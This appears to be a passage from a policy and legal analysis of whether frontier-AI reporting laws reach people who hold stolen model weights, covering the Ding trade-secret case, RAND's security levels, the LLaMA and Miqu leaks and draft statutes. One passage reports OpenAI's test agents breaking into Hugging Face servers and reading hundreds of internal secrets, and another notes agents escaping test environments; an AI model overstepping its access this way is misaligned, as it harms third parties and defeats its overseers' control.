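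The best-known American prosecution over AI secrets concerned chips and data centres, not the weights of a frontier model. Linwei Ding, a software engineer, joined Google in 2019. According to the Justice Department's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage*, Ding uploaded more than two thousand pages of confidential material to a personal cloud account between about May 2022 and April 2023. The material described Google's AI chips and the software that links thousands of them into a supercomputer for training and running large models.

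During this period, Ding discussed becoming chief technology officer of a Chinese start-up and began founding an AI company in China. Ding told investors that the company could adapt Google's designs to make its own AI supercomputer. Ding moved the files onto a personal computer in December 2023 and resigned within two weeks.

At the trial, the defence argued that Ding had never used, transferred or tried to sell the files, according to Bloomberg Government's *Google AI Espionage Trial Ends With Focus on Engineer’s Intent* (2026). Under the trade secret law, copying with the necessary intent is enough for a conviction. In January 2026, the jury convicted Ding on seven counts of trade secret theft and seven of economic espionage.

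On 20 August, Judge Vince Chhabria overturned Ding's espionage convictions because prosecutors had not proved that Ding intended or knew that the Chinese government would benefit, according to Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026). Chhabria had earlier held, according to Courthouse News, that an espionage conviction did not require the Chinese government to have sponsored the theft. But the evidence suggested only that Ding had come to hope to "make money off the Chinese government", a phrase quoted in MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding acquitted of economic espionage by US judge* (2026). Chhabria left the seven theft convictions in place.

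On 1 September, Chhabria sentenced Ding to one day less than a year in prison, followed by two years of supervised release, according to Miller (2026), in *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets*. Ding must also pay nearly $190,000 in restitution and a fine, which Miller gives as $2,500 and Business Today (2026) as $25,000. Each theft count carried a maximum of ten years. MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft* reported in October that Ding was appealing.

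Prosecutors could face a similar difficulty if weights were stolen. If the foreign seller were a private company that hoped to win government contracts, that hope alone would not be enough to prove economic espionage. Trade secret theft would be much easier to prove.

On 19 October 2026, the State Department sanctioned Ding's company and four entities connected with MiraclePlus, a Chinese start-up investor, according to VOA Chinese's *US Sanctions Five Chinese Entities Involved in Theft of Google Trade Secrets* (2026). It acted under a separate law, the Protecting American Intellectual Property Act, which requires sanctions on foreign persons who engage in or benefit from significant theft of American trade secrets. These sanctions stop Americans from buying significant amounts of the entities' shares or debt.

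Officials could use the same law against the foreign seller, even if somebody else had stolen the weights. They could not use it against the US company, because the law covers only foreign persons.

### Punishment without a duty to report, test or secure

The criminal laws on trade secrets and computer intrusion prohibit theft and unauthorized access, but they provide no procedure for someone who already holds a copy of the weights to report it. A licence application under the Diffusion Rule would have given the government some information about a copy and its destination, but a thief who wanted to stay hidden would not have applied.

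Prosecutors must prove that a stolen model's weights were a trade secret, but they do not need to know what the model can do. A weak model's weights can be a trade secret just as a frontier model's can. Even if the case ends in a conviction, no regulator has to test whether the copy will help someone make a weapon.

The theft laws also do not require a thief to secure the copy. If the foreign seller left the weights on an unprotected server and a second group downloaded them, the seller's poor security would not be a separate offence. The trade secret laws give the original developer a reason to protect its weights, because they cover only information that the owner has taken reasonable measures to keep secret. A developer that does not take such measures loses this protection but faces no penalty under those laws.

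Criminal cases are also slow. Prosecutors first charged Ding in March 2024, almost two years after the first uploads, and the court sentenced him two and a half years after that. The holder of a stolen model could use it throughout a similar investigation. A court could order a convicted thief to surrender known copies, but it could not recover copies that investigators had not found.

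## Whether it matters that these laws miss thieves

Most people who might run a stolen model have nothing to report under the compute-threshold laws. A defender of those laws could argue that this gap does little harm, because they would never have reported anyway.

### Why the gap might be harmless

A thief who has already broken hacking and trade-secret laws is unlikely to report the stolen model to a regulator. A foreign state can also ignore the reporting duty, because no American or European regulator can inspect its computers or fine its officers. Extending the duty to thieves would mostly add a reporting offence to conduct that already carries years in prison.

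*Certified Safe* (2024), a proposal for licensing frontier models in the United States, treats the 10^26 threshold in the 2023 executive order much as Heim and Koessler do, as a filter that leaves regulators a small pool of models to examine. A stolen copy adds no new model to that pool. On this view, the threshold was meant to select models for scrutiny and is poorly suited to finding thieves.

The people who worry most about theft partly support this argument, because they focus on the developer. *Certified Safe* calls getting a model's weights "functionally equivalent to having trained the model oneself" and warns that the theft of a future frontier model could be disastrous. It proposes that a federal agency approve the developer's security before training begins, since thieves can take a model as soon as it exists.

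*AI Emergency Preparedness* (Wasil, Smith and colleagues, 2024) describes a scenario in which a US company has built a very powerful model and paused further development until it has better safeguards. A foreign state steals the weights, probably with an insider's help, and uses the model to build more powerful ones. The state might lose control of these new models or use them to attack other countries.

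In this scenario, the US government's best chance is to discover the plan before the theft, for example by intercepting communications. Afterwards it has few options, because nobody can "unrelease" the weights. Wasil and colleagues therefore want most preparation to go into prevention. The government could lock down the data centre, negotiate with the suspected attacker, disrupt its hacking operations or move the most dangerous research into a secure national laboratory. Requiring the thief to report would not help with any of this.

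Another point in the defenders' favour is that having the weights is as good as having trained the model only for someone who wants to use it. *Dave Banerjee's Shortform*, a forum post on why anyone would steal weights, notes that they reveal a model's architecture but little else about how the developer made it. A company that has completed a frontier training run can probably do a larger one next year. A thief may not know how to, so its copy will fall behind as other companies train better models. A government that wants to know who will have the most capable models in two years therefore learns more from a list of training runs than from a list of those who have stolen models.

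An important exception is a stolen model that is good at AI research, because the thief can use it to catch up. Banerjee gives the example of an unreleased model that makes its users' research five times as fast, which would be worth far more to a country that is behind than a model it could already rent online.

### How well laboratories protect their weights

The gap can do harm only once someone outside the developer has a copy of the model. The most detailed public study of how that might happen is by RAND (2024), an American research organisation. RAND interviewed 32 experts from government, the security industry and AI companies, and listed 38 ways to steal weights or reproduce a model, from guessing passwords to bribing employees. It also defined five security levels by the attackers each should stop. Level 3 should stop criminal syndicates and disgruntled employees, and Level 5 should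 stop most top-priority operations by the most capable states.

RAND concluded that reaching Level 5 was "currently not possible" and would probably require help from national security agencies. The experts largely agreed about the two lowest levels but disagreed widely about the highest. Some thought the Level 3 measures would stop anyone, while others thought no system could seriously hinder the best state attackers.

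That was in mid-2024, and the public evidence since then consists mostly of individual incidents. The most telling is the attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents in July 2026. According to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), the agents ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers and downloaded four private code repositories. They also broke into OpenAI's internal systems and read 956 stored secrets (credentials like passwords and access keys).

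The intruder in this incident was OpenAI's own software, which started from a better position than a foreign hacker would, and the incident did not involve stolen weights. But a company whose test agents can read hundreds of its secrets is probably far below Level 5.

Outside firms are another weak point. *How a cavalcade of blunders gave unauthorized users access to Claude Mythos*, from Tom's Hardware, describes how outsiders got into Anthropic's restricted model with the help of information from a data breach. Using a model without permission is different from copying it. The article also reports that hackers allegedly took around four terabytes of data from Mercor, a recruitment company that handles data for AI developers.

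### No public theft in 2025 or 2026

No confirmed theft of a frontier model's weights in 2025 or 2026 appears to be public. The closest thing to an official accusation of such theft came in September 2026, when three US agencies said that six Chinese AI companies had used large-scale distillation to extract abilities from Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok. eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks* (2026) describes the warning as being about training on the models' answers. If the agencies are right, demand for American models' abilities is strong, but companies can get some of those abilities without breaking into a developer's network.

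The lack of a public case is weak evidence that no theft has happened. Early in 2023, a hacker got into an online forum where OpenAI's staff discussed the company's technology. OpenAI told its employees and board but not the public, according to ITPro's *Hackers stole OpenAI product secrets in 2023 data breach* (2024), because the hacker had taken no customer or partner data and seemed to have no ties to a government. KQED, a public broadcaster in San Francisco, similarly notes that no rule requires companies to disclose publicly when AI agents escape their test environments, so a company's silence doesn't mean it has had no escapes.

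State hackers are especially hard to detect. Many of the national security experts RAND spoke to said that the vast majority of the most sophisticated state attacks they knew of had never become public. Suppose someone thinks there is a 20% chance that a state has already stolen a frontier model, and that nine in ten such thefts stay secret. Hearing of no theft should then lower the estimate only to

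(0.2 × 0.9) ÷ (0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8) ≈ 18%.

The 20% is only an illustration. Nobody has published a good estimate of the real figure.

### The LLaMA and Miqu leaks

RAND counts at least one of two older leaks of model weights, and perhaps both, as the permanent loss of a model that was then among the best available.

In February 2023, Meta offered its language model LLaMA to researchers who applied for access. About a week later, someone posted a link to the weights on the message board 4chan. Within days, hobbyists were running the smaller versions on laptops, and programmers were writing free software to make this easier. Meta asked websites to take copies down but could not recall files that people had already downloaded. Newspapers covered the leak, and in June two US senators wrote to Meta with questions about it.

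The other leak was in January 2024, when an anonymous user uploaded a model called Miqu to Hugging Face. Arthur Mensch, chief executive of the French developer Mistral, confirmed that it was an older Mistral model and that an employee of a customer with early access had leaked it. Mensch didn't demand its removal, but suggested on the download page that the uploader credit Mistral.

Neither model was anywhere near today's thresholds for the most capable models. The largest LLaMA had 65 billion parameters, and Meta trained it on 1.4 trillion tokens, which gives

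6 × (6.5×10^10) × (1.4×10^12) ≈ 5.5×10^23 FLOP.

This is about one-eighteenth of the EU threshold and less than a hundredth of the American ones. Mistral had made Miqu by further training Meta's 70-billion-parameter Llama 2, which took about 8.4×10^23 FLOP to train. Mistral did not publish how much compute it added, but it is very unlikely to have added about eleven times as much as Meta had used, which it would have needed to reach the EU threshold.

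The leaks don't show a frontier-model law failing to catch a thief, because these thresholds would not have covered Meta or Mistral either. They are better evidence about who ends up holding a leaked model. Neither leak required a sophisticated attack, and most of the people who used the models had neither broken into a system nor trained a model. Unlike most thieves, many of them discussed their work openly on public websites.

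This openness may not carry over to a more dangerous model. Downloading LLaMA carried little legal risk in practice, and Meta gave away the weights of LLaMA's successor a few months later. A company that found the weights of a leading 2026 model on a file-sharing site would have much more to worry about.

### What governments would not know

In the worked case, a regulator's records would list one model with one developer. But if the intelligence service, the foreign seller and the US company all have copies, four organisations can use the model, including the developer. After a leak like LLaMA's, thousands of organisations could use it.

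Whether a model has been stolen matters when a government has to decide how quickly to act. Suppose a new model is exceptionally good at finding flaws in software, and officials believe that only its developer has it. They might give software companies three months to fix the flaws before the model goes on sale. If a foreign intelligence service already has a copy, it could exploit the same flaws during those three months.

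In *The Closing Window*, Barnett (2026), a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, considers a more extreme situation, in which governments decide they must stop dangerous AI development. The paper describes a system that bans training above a compute threshold but lets people keep running existing models. The system works only if those models are not too dangerous. If one of them is, governments must also control who runs it, which is much harder because running it takes so few chips.

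A secret theft would make this harder still. Barnett thinks that authorities might be able to stop the weights from spreading further if only a small group had them, though verifying that nobody had made another copy would be extremely difficult. Knowing who has the weights is therefore most valuable soon after a theft, while few have them. Wasil and colleagues suggest that responding to a theft may require coordinating with everyone who has the weights, which is impossible without knowing who they are.

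These arguments are strongest for models that could cause a catastrophe. For a weaker model, a government can accept an incomplete list of holders, as it does with openly released models. A reporting duty also may not improve the list much, because it would add only the holders who obey the law.

### Which precautions still work for a copy

Car registers list owners as well as manufacturers, partly because a car needs insurance and safety inspections whoever built it. Some precautions the AI laws require must also be repeated for each copy of a model. Others remain at least partly useful after a theft.

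| The original developer's precaution | Does it still work for a stolen copy? |
|---|---|
| Testing the model for dangerous abilities | Yes, until the holder trains the copy further or gives it new tools |
| Training the model to refuse dangerous requests | Only until the holder trains this behaviour away |
| Filtering and monitoring customers' requests | No, because the filters run on the developer's own service |
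| Protecting the weights from theft | No, because the holder decides how to store its copy |
| Reporting serious incidents | Only if the developer finds out that its model was involved |

Defenders of the present laws can point out that a government with the developer's test results already knows roughly what a stolen copy can do, and would learn little by making the thief repeat the tests. But the tests may have shown that the model was safe to release only with filters, monitoring and secure storage. Once such a model is stolen, its only working safeguard is its trained refusals, which Banerjee expects attackers to remove if they want to misuse it.

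### The foreign intelligence service

The gap in the reporting laws does almost no harm when the thief is the intelligence service. The service would not report its copy however the law was worded, and regulators would gain no useful power over it from a duty it ignored. The service also gains nothing from the gap, since it would have stolen the weights whether or not the law required a report.

The resulting lack of information is still a serious problem, but it is one for intelligence agencies and security staff to address. The original developer can help by reporting the theft if it notices. An intelligence service that steals a model might also pass copies to others. Banerjee suggests that another state might pay more than $100 million for a frontier model, although openly released models only a few months behind the frontier would reduce the value of a stolen one.

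### The foreign seller

The seller is a harder case, but may also be rare. Banerjee doubts that anyone could profit by selling public access to a stolen model, because the original developer has more chips and lower costs. The developer could also recognise its own model, for example by training it to give a particular response to a secret phrase and then trying that phrase on the seller's chatbot.

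The argument about price is not conclusive. At the 2024 prices used earlier, running the model in the worked case costs at least $0.70 per million tokens in chip time. To recover the roughly $210 million it spent on training over 100 trillion tokens, the original developer has to charge another $2.10 per million, which the thief doesn't. The developer can cut its price to the cost of running the model, since the training money is already spent, but it would then lose that investment. The thief could also avoid competing on price by selling something the developer won't, such as the same model without safeguards.

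A company selling a stolen model probably wouldn't report itself, but a reporting duty might still be useful. American tax law requires criminals to declare illegal income, and although they seldom do, prosecutors used that law to convict the gangster Al Capone in 1931. A regulator might find it much easier to show that a company sells a frontier model and has reported nothing than to prove who broke into a server years earlier. The advantage is limited if the seller has no staff or money within the regulator's reach.

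### The US company with the leaked copy

The gap matters most for the US company, because it is the only one of the three holders likely to change its behaviour in response to a reporting rule. It has an address, lawyers and a business to protect, and it did not carry out the theft.

The US company might not report if it knows that the weights are stolen, because a report could help prosecutors build a trade secret case against it. The Supreme Court held in *Haynes v. United States* (1968) that the government can't punish someone for failing to register an illegal gun if registering it would amount to a confession. Companies don't have this protection against self-incrimination, so the US company could not refuse to report on that ground. An engineer who had downloaded the weights for personal use perhaps could. Many companies in this position would probably delete the file and say nothing.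 The government would then learn little, but one fewer copy would be in use.

If the company believes the release was lawful, it has no reason to think a rule about stolen models applies to it. It would report only if the duty to report depended on something it could check for itself, such as the model's abilities.

The most promising case is a company that buys a software tool from a contractor in good faith and learns a year later that the tool runs on leaked weights. Reporting this promptly would help show that the company had not meant to profit from a theft. The compute-threshold laws do not require it to report and give it no official channel for doing so.

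There is no good evidence of how many companies like this a frontier leak would produce. The LLaMA leak suggests that many people could have copies within days, but most of its visible users were hobbyists and researchers, and few of them would have had the chips to run the model in the worked case. Even a few hundred companies would be a problem if someone discovered a new danger in the model, because the regulator would have no list of companies to warn.

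## Legal wording that would reach a holder who did not train

Lawmakers could extend a reporting duty to holders such as the US company by attaching the duty to having the weights, passing the original developer's duties to whoever gets the model next, regulating any model that reaches a certain level of ability, or regulating companies by how much they spend on AI.

### A duty on anyone who has the weights

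The 2023 executive order covered anyone who came to "acquire, develop, or possess" a large computing cluster. A rule for weights could borrow its verbs:

> Any person who acquires or possesses a working copy of the weights of a model trained with more than 10^26 operations, or who runs such a copy for customers in the United States, must notify the Secretary of Commerce within 14 days.

The US company would have to file a notice two weeks after downloading the file. The foreign seller would also have to file one because of the wording about customers, but collecting a penalty from it would be no easier. A statute could also name foreign government agencies, but the intelligence service would ignore it.

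The clause should also cover altered copies. A holder can shrink the one-terabyte file in the worked case to about 250 gigabytes by storing each weight less precisely. Without words such as "or weights derived from them", the holder could argue that the smaller file is a different model.

The main drawback of a reporting duty based on possession is that it would burden people who have done nothing wrong. Amazon and Google sell access to Anthropic's Claude models through their cloud services, and a cloud company that runs another developer's model may well possess a copy. A company that only rents out machines is in a worse position, because a customer might store stolen weights on them without its knowledge. Customers who use a model online have no copy and would not have to report. But if a developer openly released a model above the threshold, everyone who downloaded it would have to notify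 Commerce, making the few important notices hard to find among thousands of others.

Exemptions could remove most of this burden. Lawmakers could exempt anyone whose copy the original developer has authorised, any host that doesn't know what its customers store, and any model the developer has published. The last exemption needs the words "by the developer or with its permission". Without them, a thief could arguably free a model from control by posting it online, as under the Diffusion Rule.

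### How a holder would know the training compute

A holder can't read the training compute from the file. For the model in the worked case, the total exceeds the American threshold only if the training run used more than

10^26 ÷ (6 × 5×10^11) ≈ 3.3×10^13 tokens,

or about 67 per parameter, compared with seven for the EU threshold. Someone with an unlabelled file therefore can't safely assume that the model is above the American one, since Meta used nearly forty for Llama 3.1 405B.

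*The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, a law journal article, adds that there is no agreed standard for measuring training compute and that developers haven't published the figure for many models. Most estimates count only the final pre-training run, but the EU counts more than that, so two honest holders of the same file could reach different totals.

The simplest remedy is for Commerce to publish a list of models above the threshold and limit the reporting duty to people who know, or have good reason to believe, that they have a listed model. The engineers at the US company probably know whose model they are running, so they could check the list to see whether they must report it. Publishing the list would also reveal which unreleased models exist, so Commerce might have to omit some of them.

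### When a report is a confession

The exemption for authorised copies causes a constitutional problem because it leaves the duty mostly on people who have weights without permission, many of whom have committed a crime. The Fifth Amendment bars the government from compelling a person to be a witness against themselves in a criminal case.

The Supreme Court dealt with a very similar duty in *Haynes v. United States* (1968). The National Firearms Act of 1934 required owners to register machine guns, sawed-off shotguns and some other weapons. Anyone who had made or bought such a weapon through the Act's procedures was already on record, so the separate duty to register fell almost entirely on people who had broken the Act. Officials could pass the registrations to prosecutors. The Court held, seven to one, that someone who properly claimed the privilege against self-incrimination had a complete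 defence to a charge of failing to register or of possessing an unregistered weapon.

Congress rewrote the law within nine months. The new version requires makers and importers to register each weapon, and sellers to register it to the buyer before handing it over. Possessing an unregistered weapon is a crime, but the law no longer requires holders to incriminate themselves by registering, because they cannot register a weapon they already have (apart from a short amnesty in 1968). Congress also barred prosecutors from using the information people file against them for offences committed before or at the time of filing.

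In *United States v. Freed* (1971), a case about unregistered hand grenades, the Court upheld the amended National Firearms Act. It also held that prosecutors did not have to prove that the defendants knew the grenades were unregistered, because nobody would be surprised to learn that having hand grenades is not an innocent act. In *Staples v. United States* (1994), however, the Court required proof that the defendant knew his rifle had the features that made it a machine gun.

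The rewritten law suggests another clause for model weights:

> No person may knowingly possess a working copy of a listed model's weights unless the original developer has registered that person as a recipient.

Registration would require less paperwork for lawful holders than individual notices, since each developer could cover all its hosts and customers in one filing. Investigators who found an unregistered copy would not have to prove who had broken into the developer's network, but if a court followed *Staples*, they would have to prove that the holder knew what the file was.

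But the government would get information only from lawful suppliers, not from the thieves. The clause would also be harsh on a company that bought a software tool in good faith and later found leaked weights inside it, because the company would be committing an offence as soon as it found them. Lawmakers could give such a company 30 days to report the copy and delete it.

Drafters could instead keep the duty to notify and apply it to every holder, authorised or not. In *California v. Byers* (1971), the Court upheld a law requiring drivers in an accident to stop and give their names, partly because it applied to the public at large and not to a group suspected of crime. A duty on all holders of frontier weights would resemble that law more than the one in *Haynes*. Exempting lawful holders from a possession clause therefore reduces their burden but makes the clause easier to challenge in court.

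A third option is to copy the limit on how prosecutors can use a filing. The drawback is that a thief who reported early could later argue that prosecutors had built their case on the report.

### Why the US company could not refuse

The privilege against self-incrimination protects people but not corporations. The Supreme Court settled this in *Hale v. Henkel* (1906), reasoning that a corporation gets its existence and powers from the state, so the state may investigate how the corporation has used them. In *Braswell v. United States* (1988), the Court held that even a company's president and sole shareholder could not refuse to hand over its records on the ground that they were incriminating.

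Under *United States v. Kordel* (1970), a company that must answer the government's questions has to find someone who can answer without incriminating themselves. The engineer who downloaded the leaked weights could decline to sign a notice to the Commerce Department, and the company would have to get another officer to sign it.

The foreign seller is also a company, so it would have no privilege against self-incrimination under American law and only a limited one under EU law. In *Orkem v Commission* (1989), a competition case, the Court of Justice held that the European Commission may demand facts and documents from a company but may not force it to admit an infringement. A rule requiring a seller to disclose which models it runs would probably be acceptable, but one requiring it to say whether it had stolen them might not be.

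The problem in *Haynes* therefore concerns individuals, such as a hobbyist with a leaked file, an employee who took a copy home, or a consultant who trades under their own name. Few of them could afford the chips to run the model in the worked case, but any of them could pass the model on to someone else.

### Duties that pass to a successor

Laws often provide that whoever takes over a business also takes over its obligations. For AI models, an ordinary clause of this kind might read:

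> A person who acquires a frontier developer's rights in a model has the developer's duties for that model.

The version of New York's RAISE bill that the legislature passed in June 2025 could reach a holder who had not trained the model. A person who received the full intellectual property rights in a frontier model, including the right to resell it, became its large developer if the previous owner kept none of those rights. The governor's amendments later replaced the bill's definition of a large developer with one based on California's.

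A theft would have met neither of that clause's conditions. A thief gets a file but no rights, and the victim keeps its copyright, its other legal claims and its own copy of the model. The term "legal successor" in the Commerce Department's 2024 proposal has the same limitation, so it would not cover any of the three holders.

A clause covering buyers is still worth having, because under SB 53 a company that bought a bankrupt lab's weights would not become a frontier developer. The clause would add almost no burden, since such sales are rare and the buyer can read the seller's records before paying.

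A drafter could widen the clause to cover theft:

> A person who obtains a working copy of a frontier model's weights from its developer, directly or through others and with or without permission, has the developer's duties for that copy. The developer also keeps those duties.

This version covers the foreign seller and the US company, which received its copy through others. It would do more than a possession notice, because a new holder would have the same duties as the developer, such as assessing risks, securing the weights or reporting incidents. The last five words keep those duties on the developer as well, so that a theft would not relieve the victim of them.

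However, the wider clause would also cover cloud companies that host a model with the developer's permission, making them responsible as though they had built it. Exempting authorised hosts would solve that, but the developer's duties would still suit a thief badly. Someone with only the weights can't describe how the developer trained the model, and much of what a developer must publish is a plan for training and releasing future models. A short list of duties written for holders, such as securing the copy and disclosing that they have it, would be more useful than the developer's full set.

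### A trigger based on what the model can do

A law could ignore the training run and regulate models by their abilities:

> Any person who runs a model that the Secretary has designated as highly capable, or that scores above the published level on the Secretary's tests, must notify the Secretary and secure the model's weights.

The US government already has a capability-based category of AI model that imposes no duties. *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, an executive order that President Trump signed on 2 June 2026, directs officials to set up a classified process for measuring the cyber abilities of AI models. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), after consulting other officials, sets the threshold for a "covered frontier model". The order does not mention training compute or who trained the model.

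The order also calls for a voluntary framework under which developers could ask the government whether a model they are building is covered, give the government access to the model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners, and help choose those partners. The order states that it does not authorise any mandatory licence or approval for new models.

A thief has no reason to take part, since that would mean handing stolen property to the NSA for inspection. Levi, Ridgway and colleagues point out in *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security* that the order sets no penalties for staying out, although a developer that does so might be at a disadvantage in winning government contracts or becoming a trusted partner. Neither benefit is available to someone hiding a stolen model.

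Some critics dispute that the framework is voluntary. The Center for American Progress, a think tank that opposes many of the administration's policies, argues in *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* that the export-control letters to Anthropic ten days after the order were a warning to every other developer. Two weeks later, OpenAI limited the launch of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. Even if the critics are right, this pressure works on companies with a famous product and a launch date, and the foreign seller and the US company have neither.

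One part of the order does apply to holders. It tells the Attorney General to prioritize prosecuting anyone who uses AI to break into or damage a computer. This would cover someone who used a stolen model for hacking, regardless of who trained it, but only after the crime.

A mandatory version of the capability trigger would work best against the foreign seller, because officials could buy a subscription, test the model and confront the company with the score even if they knew nothing about the model's origin. They could not test the US company's copy from outside, so they would depend on the company to test it. Designating a model by name would help in the US company's case. If the NSA had found that the original developer's model was covered, the finding would also apply to every unmodified copy, and the US company would only have to recognise which model it had.

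The criteria would have to be public, at least in outline. The law firm Ropes & Gray notes that, because the NSA's criteria are classified, developers may not know in advance whether their models are covered. That is tolerable in a voluntary scheme, but a court would be unlikely to let the government punish a company for overlooking a threshold it was not allowed to see. But publishing the tests would let holders train a model to fail them, which is one reason Heim and Koessler preferred compute.

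Capability tests also cost more than counting operations, and their results vary with the tools and running time the tester allows. A fixed capability level would cover more people every year. If officials set it at the abilities of the best models of 2026, openly released models could reach it within a year or so, and every company that ran one would then have to file a notice. Officials could raise the level as models improved, but the model in the worked case might then fall below it while still dangerous.

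### Regulating companies by size or spending

Dean Ball, a policy writer and former White House adviser, and Ketan Ramakrishnan, a law professor at Yale, argued for regulating companies instead of models in a 2025 paper for the Carnegie Endowment. They would apply frontier AI rules to businesses with certain characteristics, such as spending a given amount each year on AI research and development or on compute. The rules would deal largely with the company's procedures and activities. They don't reject rules based on models or uses, but would give them less weight.

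A clause along these lines, extended to cover stolen copies, might read:

> A company that, together with its affiliates, spends more than $1 billion a year on AI research and development must report every frontier model it trains, possesses or uses.

This wording would cover a large lab that stole a competitor's weights and studied them in secret, which SB 53 does not require the lab to disclose. It would burden only a handful of companies, all of which could afford compliance staff. They would need to work out a model's training compute to decide whether to list it, but not to find out whether the law applied to them.

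The law's spending threshold would miss nearly everyone else who had stolen weights, because theft lets them avoid the research spending that the law counts. Chip time for a trillion tokens costs about $700,000, which is less than a thousandth of the threshold, and none of that is research spending. The US company would be covered only if it already spent heavily on AI for other reasons.

A revenue test works slightly better against the foreign seller, which at least has revenue. But if the law applied above $500 million a year and the seller charged $1 per million tokens, it would have to sell 500 trillion tokens a year to reach the threshold, enough to keep about 50,000 A100s running at full speed. Ball's own draft statute instead applies at an average of 25 million monthly users in the United States, and anyone selling a stolen model on that scale would attract attention even without a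 reporting rule.

None of this is a strong objection to Ball and Ramakrishnan's proposal, which was meant to regulate the companies at the frontier, not a thief with one copied model. But their trigger can't replace a rule about weights if the aim is to find stolen copies.

| Clause | Intelligence service | Foreign seller | US company | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Notice from anyone with the weights | On paper only | Yes, if it has US customers | Yes | Notices from lawful holders; hard to know the training compute |
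| Ban on unregistered copies | On paper only | Yes, if US law can reach it | Yes | Criminal liability for honest buyers without a grace period |
| Ordinary successor clause | No | No | No | Almost none |
| Successor clause that includes theft | On paper only | Yes | Yes | Hosts count as developers; duties suit a thief badly |
| Capability trigger | On paper only | Yes, and officials can test its service | Yes, if it recognises or tests the model | Testing; a level that officials must keep updating |
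| Company spending or revenue | No | Only if very large | Only if already a large AI spender | Small, because few companies qualify |

The possession notice seems the best of these options for the US company, if it applies only to listed models and to people who know they have one. A capability trigger would be useful to add for the foreign seller. Lawmakers would have to decide whether a few honest reports are worth the paperwork, and nobody has good figures on how many there would be.

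### Who is covered by the FRONTIER Act

The main federal bill, the House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), uses none of this wording. It adopts California's formula, defining a frontier developer as an entity that "has trained, or initiated the training of" a model above 10^26 operations. A company that has done neither falls outside the definition, however much it spends. The bill's two size categories apply only to frontier developers. A *large* one must have had revenues above $50 million and spent at least $1 billion on AI development over the previous three years. For a *very large* one, the thresholds are $5 billion in revenues and $10 billion in spending.

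The bill omits California's separate condition about the person's own computing power. That omission would weaken the argument against treating someone who lightly fine-tunes a stolen model as a frontier developer, though the argument would still be reasonable.

The bill is much better on theft than the state laws in one respect. Its definition of a critical safety incident includes the exfiltration of a frontier model's weights, even if no one is hurt. The original developer would have to report the theft itself, which no American law now requires, to a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security.

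The bill's emergency powers could make stolen copies harder to deal with. According to the *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Trahan's office, section 8 would let the Secretary of Commerce suspend "a frontier developer's" development, deployment or internal use of a model that presents an imminent catastrophic risk. The Secretary could not issue an order against the foreign seller or the US company, because neither is a frontier developer. Section 8 would also be the only way for any federal official to restrict a frontier model on those grounds. A stolen copy is still a frontier model, so other federal officials could not restrict it on those grounds either.

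Read literally, the limit would prevent federal officials from ordering a thief to switch off a stolen model on the grounds that it was about to cause a catastrophe. They could still act on other grounds, such as theft or export controls, and a court might decide that the limit protects only frontier developers. Replacing "a frontier developer's" with "any person's" would remove the doubt.

The Under Secretary could not fix this by regulation, because the bill lets them raise the thresholds for compute, revenue and spending, but not extend the law to new kinds of people.

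Rep. Trahan's office says the bill would stop states from placing new transparency, audit and incident-reporting obligations on "AI developers" but preserve their power to regulate deployers and users. A state law requiring people who merely hold stolen weights to give notice could arguably survive the bill, because those people are not developers.

LegiScan's bill-tracking page, *US HB9925* (2026), showed in September that the bill was still before the two House committees that received it on 23 July. The broader draft it came from, the Great American AI Act, would have covered even fewer holders. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* notes that the draft largely follows the state definitions but adds a revenue threshold for all frontier developers, not just large ones.

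### Anthropic's draft bill

Anthropic has been circulating its own draft bill in Congress, and Politico published it on 16 October 2026. *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes the head of Anthropic's federal affairs team, who says the draft translates the company's earlier policy framework into legislative language.

That framework, in Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential*, would apply to models trained with more than 10^25 FLOP and "developed by" companies with over $500 million in AI revenue or more than $1 billion in AI research spending. If the bill keeps this coverage, it would include a stolen copy as well as the original, because "developed by" describes where a model came from. But the framework places its duties to test, publish and secure on "frontier developers", so a holder who did not train the model would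 have none of these duties.

The power to block a model might reach further, since the framework provides for blocking the deployment of dangerous models without specifying whose deployment. *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that under the draft the Commerce Department would have to persuade a federal court that the risk was foreseeable and imminent, and that no other agency or official could suspend a model. This procedure would be slow against a seller abroad, who could ignore the hearing and keep the service running.

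The draft seems to have been written with a legitimate developer in mind. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, notes that the court would have to consider how a blocking order would harm the frontier developer, users and the public. If the model were a stolen copy, the developer would usually welcome the order. The draft would also prevent state courts from suspending a model on catastrophic-risk grounds. A state might then be unable to stop a US company from running a dangerous leaked model unless the state could show some other wrong, such as a public nuisance. Anthropic has promised to rewrite the provisions that override state law, which it admits were "not precise enough".
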